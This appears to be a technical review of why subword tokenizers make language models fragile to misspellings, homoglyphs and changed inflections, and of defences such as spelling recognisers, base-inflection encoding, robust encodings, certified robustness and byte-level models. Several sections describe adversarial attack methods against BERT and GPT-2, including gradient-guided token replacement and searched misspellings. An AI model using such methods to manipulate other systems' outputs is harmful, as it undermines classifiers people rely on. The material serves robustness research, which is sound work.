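A subword tokenizer works from a fixed list of pieces, and one changed letter can make a word's usual pieces unusable. Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Inflections! Improving NLP for Non-Standard Englishes with Base-Inflection Encoding*, trained three common types of tokenizer on a million examples of English text. One of them, WordPiece, is the type that BERT uses. It goes through a word from left to right and at each point takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that fits. With 20,000 pieces, it split "tumbled" into "tum" and "bled". The same rule largely determines what would happen to altered versions of the word:

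| Version | Pieces | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| tumbled | tum + bled | The published split |
| tubmled (typo) | Probably tub + m + led | The word contains neither original piece |
| tumblеd (Cyrillic "е") | At least four: tum + bl + е + d | Vocabularies rarely contain pieces that mix alphabets |
| tumbling (inflection) | No more than "tum" in common with the original | "Bled" no longer fits |

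If the vocabulary lacks the Cyrillic letter altogether, WordPiece replaces the whole word with a single marker for unknown words.

Changing a word's inflection does not always split it into smaller pieces. BERT's tokenizer keeps "danced" and "dancing" whole, so changing one to the other swaps one familiar piece for another. The model cannot use their shared spelling and has to learn from its training text that they are forms of the same verb. Byte pair encoding (BPE), another common tokenization method, split "climbs" into "clim" and "bs", which hides the stem "climb".

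An edit can therefore harm a model in three ways:

- **Unfamiliar pieces.** The model learned its embeddings for "tub" and "led" from other words, and has rarely encountered them in this combination.
- **Longer input.** Two pieces become three or four, and a long text can lose its end, as some comments in Zéroe may have done.
- **Lost context.** A word that the model can't identify no longer helps it interpret the words around it.

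A typo usually does all three, but other edits can separate them. Replacing one piece with a random piece removes context but keeps the length the same. Shuffling the pieces changes only their order.

### Six perturbations inside decoder models

*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared these and four other perturbations in decoder models (generative language models). The study used 300 Wikipedia passages, four sizes of GPT-2 (from 2019) and two small versions of Qwen2.5 (from 2024).

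They measured the effect on the output in two ways. Divergence is the edit distance between the model's continuations of the clean and altered texts, divided by the length of the longer one. Loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each piece of text, so it is higher when the text surprises the model. These are the results for the smallest GPT-2, whose loss on clean text was 3.92:

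| Perturbation | Divergence at 5% | Divergence at 30% | Loss at 5% | Loss at 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random characters | 0.54 | 0.88 | 6.10 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.51 | 0.80 | 5.91 | 7.19 |
| Random pieces | 0.18 | 0.58 | 4.81 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.21 | 0.57 | 4.67 | 7.38 |
| WordNet synonyms | 0.13 | 0.42 | 4.21 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled pieces | 0.11 | 0.39 | 4.37 | 6.02 |

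The percentages count different things, so the conditions can't be compared directly at 5%, where character edits seem by far the most harmful. If each character has a 5% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of damage (1 − 0.95⁵), while the random-word condition replaces only 5% of words. It is fairer to compare character edits at 5% with random words at 30%. Their divergence is almost the same, at 0.54 and 0.57, so a misspelt word may harm the continuation about as much as a random word in its place.

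The loss is harder to interpret because it seems to include the model's predictions of the altered pieces. No model can reliably predict a random piece, however well it handles the rest of the text, which probably explains why random pieces had the highest loss at 30%. The loss for random characters may have fallen to 6.73 at a rate of 50% for a related reason, because text broken into single characters leaves fewer possibilities for the next piece.

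Inside GPT-2, Chan and colleagues took two measurements at each layer. The first, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the layer's activations for the clean text with those for the altered text. If a and ã are the two sets of activations, with one row per piece and each column shifted to average zero, then

CKA = ‖aᵀã‖² / (‖aᵀa‖ · ‖ãᵀã‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two sets have the same geometry. Random characters and typos gave the lowest values, and shuffling kept the values comparatively high.

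However, CKA compares the sets row by row. If a typo turns one piece into three, every later piece moves down two rows and no longer lines up with its counterpart in the other set. Chan and colleagues warn that these low values reflect both this misalignment and a real change in the model's representation.

The second measurement, intrinsic dimension, doesn't need matching rows. It estimates how many directions the activations vary in locally, using the distances r₁ and r₂ from each activation to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. For N activations, the estimate is

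d = N / Σ ln(r₂ / r₁)

At higher rates, random characters and typos both lowered the dimension in the early layers, while random pieces raised it more than any other perturbation. The two kinds of misspelling therefore had similar effects on every measure. Random pieces and random words produced similar divergence but different loss.

Chan and colleagues also tested attention heads, the components that move information between positions. They restored the clean output of one head at a time and measured how much of the damage disappeared. Restoring heads that tend to copy pieces removed the most damage. The test requires matching positions, so it covered only random and shuffled pieces and doesn't explain how typos cause damage.

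Not all of these patterns held across models. GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 responded to misspellings in broadly similar ways in their later layers but differed in their early layers. The most consistent result came from a version of HotFlip that replaces whole tokens. It picks positions at random, uses the gradient to list the 50 most promising replacements at each, and tries them all. In all six models, it raised both loss and divergence more than random replacements at the same positions did. At a 30% replacement rate, the loss in the smallest GPT-2 was 11.03 with HotFlip and 8.52 with random replacements. In the largest, it was 10.34 and 8.29.

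Most of this advantage came from trying the candidates. When the attack used only the replacement that the gradient ranked highest, the smallest GPT-2's loss was 8.91, not far above the result for random pieces. The gradient is evidently useful for shortlisting replacements but poor for choosing among them.

### Correcting the text first

The most direct defence is to correct the spelling before tokenization. To test this, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) first built an attack, described in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*. The attack swaps, drops, adds or mistypes letters inside words of at least four letters, leaving stopwords and each word's first and last letters unchanged. It tries single edits until one changes the model's answer. If none does, it keeps the most damaging edit and searches for a second.

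One edit lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 90.3% to 45.8%, which is worse than guessing. A reader judged that 48 of 50 successful attacks preserved the sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews. An older network with a fixed dictionary of whole words fell only from 79.2% to 58.6%. That network maps nearly all misspellings to the same unknown word. Pruthi and colleagues point out that this leaves an attacker fewer options to try than against BERT.

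Their defence is a small recurrent network that predicts the correct form of each word from its context and from three features: the first letter, the last letter, and a count of each letter in between. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" have identical features, so swapping inner letters has no effect. The network can output only the 10,000 words in its vocabulary. Any other word can be passed through unchanged, sent to a second recogniser with a 78,000-word vocabulary, or replaced with the neutral word "a".

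| Version of BERT | Clean | One edit | Two edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Random typos in the training data | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Ordinary spell-checker | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Recogniser, second vocabulary | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

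The most accurate recogniser didn't give the best protection. The version with the second vocabulary got 6.9% of words wrong and the version with the neutral word got 10.6% wrong, but the neutral-word version was more robust. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to its lower sensitivity, which is the number of distinct outputs an attacker can produce divided by the number of misspellings tried. Sensitivity was about 15% with the second vocabulary and 11% with the neutral word. Making the same mistake for many typos can be safer than making corrections that vary with the typo, because it leaves the attacker fewer inputs to choose from.

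*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) tested the recogniser against a stronger attack that can put a typo in every word. With the recogniser, BERT's average accuracy on six tasks fell from 78.2% on clean text to 35.3% under attack.

### What a corrector can erase

A corrector trained on damaged standard English learns to treat every departure from standard English as damage. Pruthi and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they moved from film reviews to news sentences. The version with the neutral word lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 84% because it replaced some correctly spelt names. They did not test dialect, but the corrector would also replace any dialect word outside the recogniser's vocabulary. "Matha" (monastery), for example, would become "a" or perhaps "math".

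Some writers use unusual spellings to add meaning. If a corrector changes "democRATs" to "democrats", it removes the insult, and a classifier that receives only the corrected text can't detect it. Leaving unknown words unchanged preserves more of what people wrote, but it also lets through more of an attacker's misspellings. A safer design might give the classifier both the original and the corrected text.

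### Encoding inflections separately

Tan and colleagues' Base-Inflection Encoding (BITE) represents inflected words differently without correcting them. A tagger labels each word's part of speech, and a dictionary lookup replaces each inflected noun, verb or adjective with its base form. BITE then adds a symbol for the inflection to preserve the grammatical information, and an ordinary subword tokenizer processes the result.

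Here is how this would probably work on the question about the suspended team and the version that fooled SpanBERT:

| Text | After encoding |
| --- | --- |
| When is the suspended team scheduled to return? | When be VBZ the suspend VBN team schedule VBN to return ? |
| When are the suspended team schedule to returned? | When be VBP the suspend VBN team schedule to return VBN ? |

VBZ and VBP mark present-tense forms, and VBN marks a past participle. The original and attacked sentences have the same base forms, so the attack can change only the symbols between them. A corrector would replace the writer's grammar with standard grammar, but the encoding keeps "he want" and "he wants" different, and a program can usually reconstruct the original text.

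Tan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with and without the encoding and ran Morpheus separately against each version. They also compared the encoding with adversarial fine-tuning on random inflections. The table shows F1 for all questions in SQuAD 2.0 and accuracy for natural language inference, with a separate column for genres absent from the training data.

| Version of BERT | Questions, clean / attacked | Inference, clean / attacked | New genres, clean / attacked |
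| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 72.75 / 59.32 | 83.44 / 58.70 | 83.59 / 59.75 |
| BITE | 72.71 / 69.23 | 83.01 / 76.11 | 83.50 / 76.64 |
| BITE, one more epoch | 73.69 / 70.66 | 82.21 / 81.05 | 83.36 / 81.04 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 74.45 / 68.23 | 83.86 / 83.87 | 83.86 / 75.77 |

BITE removed most of the damage while barely lowering performance on clean text. Tan and colleagues also conclude that adversarial fine-tuning works less well on new genres, because its score under attack falls from 83.87 to 75.77. But 83.87 is probably a mistake, because it is higher than the clean score and Morpheus keeps only changes that increase the model's loss. If the true figure is lower, the evidence for this conclusion may disappear.

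For translation into German, BITE raised BLEU under attack from 14.71 to 17.77 and on clean text from 29.13 to 29.61. BLEU was still 40% lower under attack than on clean text, partly because translation depends on the inflections that the attack changes. When Tan and colleagues replaced all the grammatical symbols with one meaningless symbol, BLEU under attack rose further, to 20.91, but clean BLEU fell to 28.14. Ignoring inflection makes a model more robust but removes information that some tasks require.

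The dialect results are weaker than they look. Tan and colleagues measured pseudo-perplexity, which is lower when BERT predicts hidden parts of a text more easily. Without any training on dialect, BITE lowered it from 92.58 to 52.67 on Singaporean forum posts and from 13.92 to 9.84 on interviews with African Americans. On standard English, it rose slightly from 7.72 to 7.92.

Pseudo-perplexity averages the prediction loss over the number of words and symbols, and BITE increases that number by adding symbols. The total loss on the interviews barely changed, from 452,269 to 453,031. Averaged over the original words, pseudo-perplexity is about 14 with or without BITE. Tan and colleagues consider this calculation unfair because every added symbol also adds to the loss. They have a point, because the added symbols raised the total loss on standard English by 17%, so the base forms may have offset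 a similar increase on dialect. Still, the experiment doesn't show that BERT would answer dialect speakers' questions more accurately.

BITE also depends on its tagger, which can fail on the kind of text BITE is meant to help with. In "it could turns out even better", the tagger labelled "turns" as an uninflected noun, so BITE left the word whole.

### Giving misspellings the same code

Jones and colleagues apply a similar idea to spelling. Their robust encodings replace each word with a code that it shares with its likely misspellings, so most typos no longer change the model's input. But different words can share a typo. For example, "aut" can come from inserting a "u" into "at" or deleting the "n" from "aunt". "At" and "aunt" must therefore have the same code for "aut" to be encoded correctly in both cases.

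The method groups the 100,000 most frequent English words in advance:

1. It links every pair of words that can turn into the same typo.
2. It starts with each word in its own group and merges groups when this improves a balance of two scores, γ · fidelity + (1 − γ) · stability. Stability is higher when the typos of a word lead to few different codes, and fidelity is higher when frequent words keep separate codes.
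3. It represents each group by its most frequent word, and gives a typo the code of the most frequent word that could have produced it.

With γ = 0, words connected by a chain of shared typos all end up in the same group. Jones and colleagues mainly use γ = 0.3, which keeps common words such as "at" and "about" in separate groups.

The encoding makes it possible to check exactly whether any allowed misspelling of a sentence changes the model's answer. The sentence "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 misspelt versions under the paper's rules, far too many to test. But most sentences have fewer than nine possible encodings, and 66% of the film reviews have only one, so a program can run the model on each encoding instead.

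The table gives average accuracy on six tasks. The first three rows show accuracy under a limited search, which may have missed successful attacks, while the last two show the true worst case.

| Version of BERT | Clean | With typos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 86.2 | 6.6 |
| Random typos in the training data | 83.1 | 12.2 |
| Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| Robust encodings, γ = 0 | 72.7 | 70.0 |
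| Robust encodings, γ = 0.3 | 76.1 | 71.3 |

The loss of 10 points on clean text is large, and it was even larger where exact wording matters. On one inference task, clean accuracy fell from 84.6% to 69.1%. On a smaller one with two possible answers, accuracy under attack was 49.8%, no better than guessing. Like a corrector, the encoding can also replace a correctly spelt rare word with a common one.

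### Certified robustness within an edit distance

Other methods guarantee that a classifier f gives the same answer to every text within a fixed edit distance r of the original x:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ r

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) calculates how many character edits are guaranteed not to change the answer of a convolutional network that processes characters. Let g be the margin, the score of the correct label minus that of a wrong one, and let G be a calculated upper bound on how much inserting, deleting or replacing one character can change g. The guaranteed number of edits is the smallest value of g/G across the wrong labels, rounded down. For example, if the smallest value comes from a margin of 2.5 and a G of 1, no two edits can change the answer.

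G is the product of a worst-case factor for each layer, so the program can compute the guarantee with a single run of the model. The guarantee is cautious because one text is unlikely to trigger the worst case in every layer at once. On news topics, the method verified 38.80% of items against any single edit and 13.93% against any two, though many of the remaining items may also be safe.

Randomised deletion doesn't depend on the network's structure. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced it for sequences, and *CERT-ED* (2024) extended it to texts with more than two possible labels. The classifier deletes each piece of the text with probability p, labels the remainder, repeats this many times, and takes a vote. Suppose an attacker replaces r pieces. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all of them, and what remains could equally have come from the original text. The attack can therefore change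 each label's share of the vote by at most 1 − pʳ, and it can't change the winner as long as

2(1 − pʳ) < the winner's lead

If the vote is 95% to 5%, the lead is 0.9, and the guarantee covers five replaced pieces when p is 0.9 but none when p is 0.5. A strong guarantee therefore requires a classifier that can classify a text from a small part of it, which is easier with a long article than with a short review. For this reason, *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) makes the deletion rate depend on the text's length.

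They report that this increases the median number of texts covered by a guarantee by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of 200 pieces with a vocabulary of 30,000, that is only about five more edits, because each additional replacement multiplies the number of possible texts by roughly a million. These edits are to pieces rather than characters, so the typo in "tubmled" would probably count as three, because it turns two pieces into three different ones.

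The guarantees compare as follows:

| Method | What the guarantee covers | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust encodings | One inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped letter inside every word | Changes to a word's first or last letter, two edits in a word, joined words |
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | Any one or two character edits anywhere in the text, for some texts | Longer attacks, and models such as BERT |
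| Randomised deletion | A limited number of edits to pieces, with high probability | Attacks that misspell many words |

A model can meet any of these guarantees and still give the wrong answer. For example, a classifier certified against single edits must give "not funny" and "now funny" the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. The usefulness of such a guarantee depends on whether the edits it covers all preserve the meaning.

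### Models that process bytes

*Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2025) removes the subword vocabulary and splits text only at spaces. A small encoder turns the bytes of each word (one byte per plain English letter) into a word embedding, a large network processes the sequence of words, and a small decoder spells out the next word byte by byte. A typo inside a word therefore adds no positions to the large network's input, and the encoder still receives all the unchanged letters.

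Neitemeier and colleagues trained this model and an ordinary subword model on the same text with the same amount of compute, at three sizes. They then shuffled, replaced or deleted 10% of the characters in each word of the test questions, or put the questions in capitals. The hierarchical model lost less accuracy under every change and at every size. With capitals, the subword model lost three times as much accuracy. Given the prompt "The quick brwon", the hierarchical model continued with "fox jumps over the lazy dog" and the subword model with "-out of the 1980s".

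Scores on clean text were mostly similar. The largest hierarchical model did somewhat worse on the tasks used for the robustness test, scoring 44.2% against 46.8% on difficult science questions, for example. It was much better at predicting the last word of a passage. Both models scored only about 32% on MMLU, so text edits could not lower their accuracy much on that test.

The perturbations were random, and a search for the most harmful ones might give a different result. Pruthi and colleagues found that a character-only network was more fragile than a word-level one, because every misspelling gave it a distinct input. Every misspelling also gives the hierarchical model a distinct input. That model depends on spaces too, so joining two words would probably harm it more than a typo. The simple rule of splitting at spaces doesn't suit Chinese, but Neitemeier and colleagues report promising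 results with a more general rule.

How a model groups its bytes also matters. MegaByte (2023) uses fixed-size chunks, so inserting one letter shifts every later boundary relative to the text. At the smallest model size, with eight-byte chunks, it did worse than the hierarchical model on nearly every clean task. According to Neitemeier and colleagues, neither the MegaByte paper nor a 2024 paper on a byte-level model that marks word boundaries tested robustness.

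### Constraining the answer

Some apparent failures arise when a model writes its answer rather than when it reads the prompt. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, made small changes to the spacing of multiple-choice prompts, such as adding a space after "Answer:". Accuracy on questions of everyday knowledge fell from 62.1% to 34.3% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 43.0% to zero for Gemma 3 1B.

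A score of zero suggests that Gemma had stopped giving answers in the expected format, since random guessing would score higher. The proposed method subtracts a penalty from the probability of every piece that isn't on a list of permitted answers, then adds up the results over several steps and selects the highest total. Together with a clearer instruction about the permitted answers, it restored Llama to 56.1% and Gemma to just over 40%. The method requires no training and very little computing, but it works only when someone can list the possible answers in advance. It also doesn't help when a model has misunderstood a misspelt question.

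### Gains and costs compared with adversarial training

Three of these defences have been compared directly with training on perturbed text. The table shows how much of ordinary BERT's performance drop under attack each one recovered, calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Defence | Loss recovered | Change on clean text (points) | Extra computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One typo per review | Word recogniser | 66% | −2.0 | A small network runs on every input |
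| | Adversarial training | 3% | −0.7 | Repeated rounds of attack and training |
| A typo in any word | Robust encodings | 81% | −10.1 | A lookup for each word |
| | Random typos in training | 7% | −3.1 | Five times as much training data |
| Inflections, questions | BITE | 74% | 0.0 | A tagger, and up to about 13% more pieces |
| | Adversarial fine-tuning | 66% | +1.7 | One epoch on a much larger dataset |

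Training on perturbed text protects a model against changed inflections about as well as a special encoding does, but it hardly helps against typos chosen by an attacker. This is probably because an English verb has only a few forms, while a long word has hundreds of possible misspellings. Pruthi and colleagues found that their adversarially trained models did not learn to resist typos in words that had been intact during training. Training on the same kind of edit used in the test worked better in Zéroe, but those edits were random, not chosen to exploit misspellings that the training had missed.

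Developers can build the encodings once and use them for many tasks, though they still have to fine-tune each model on the encoded text. Certified methods and the hierarchical model require more resources. Randomised deletion needs many runs of the classifier for each input. The hierarchical model has to be trained from scratch. It also needs more memory, since the largest version has 9.2 billion parameters in its main network, compared with 7.0 billion in the whole subword model that takes the same compute to run. But when Neitemeier and colleagues continued its training on German, it needed only about half as much compute per document as the subword model, whose English tokenizer broke German words into many small pieces.
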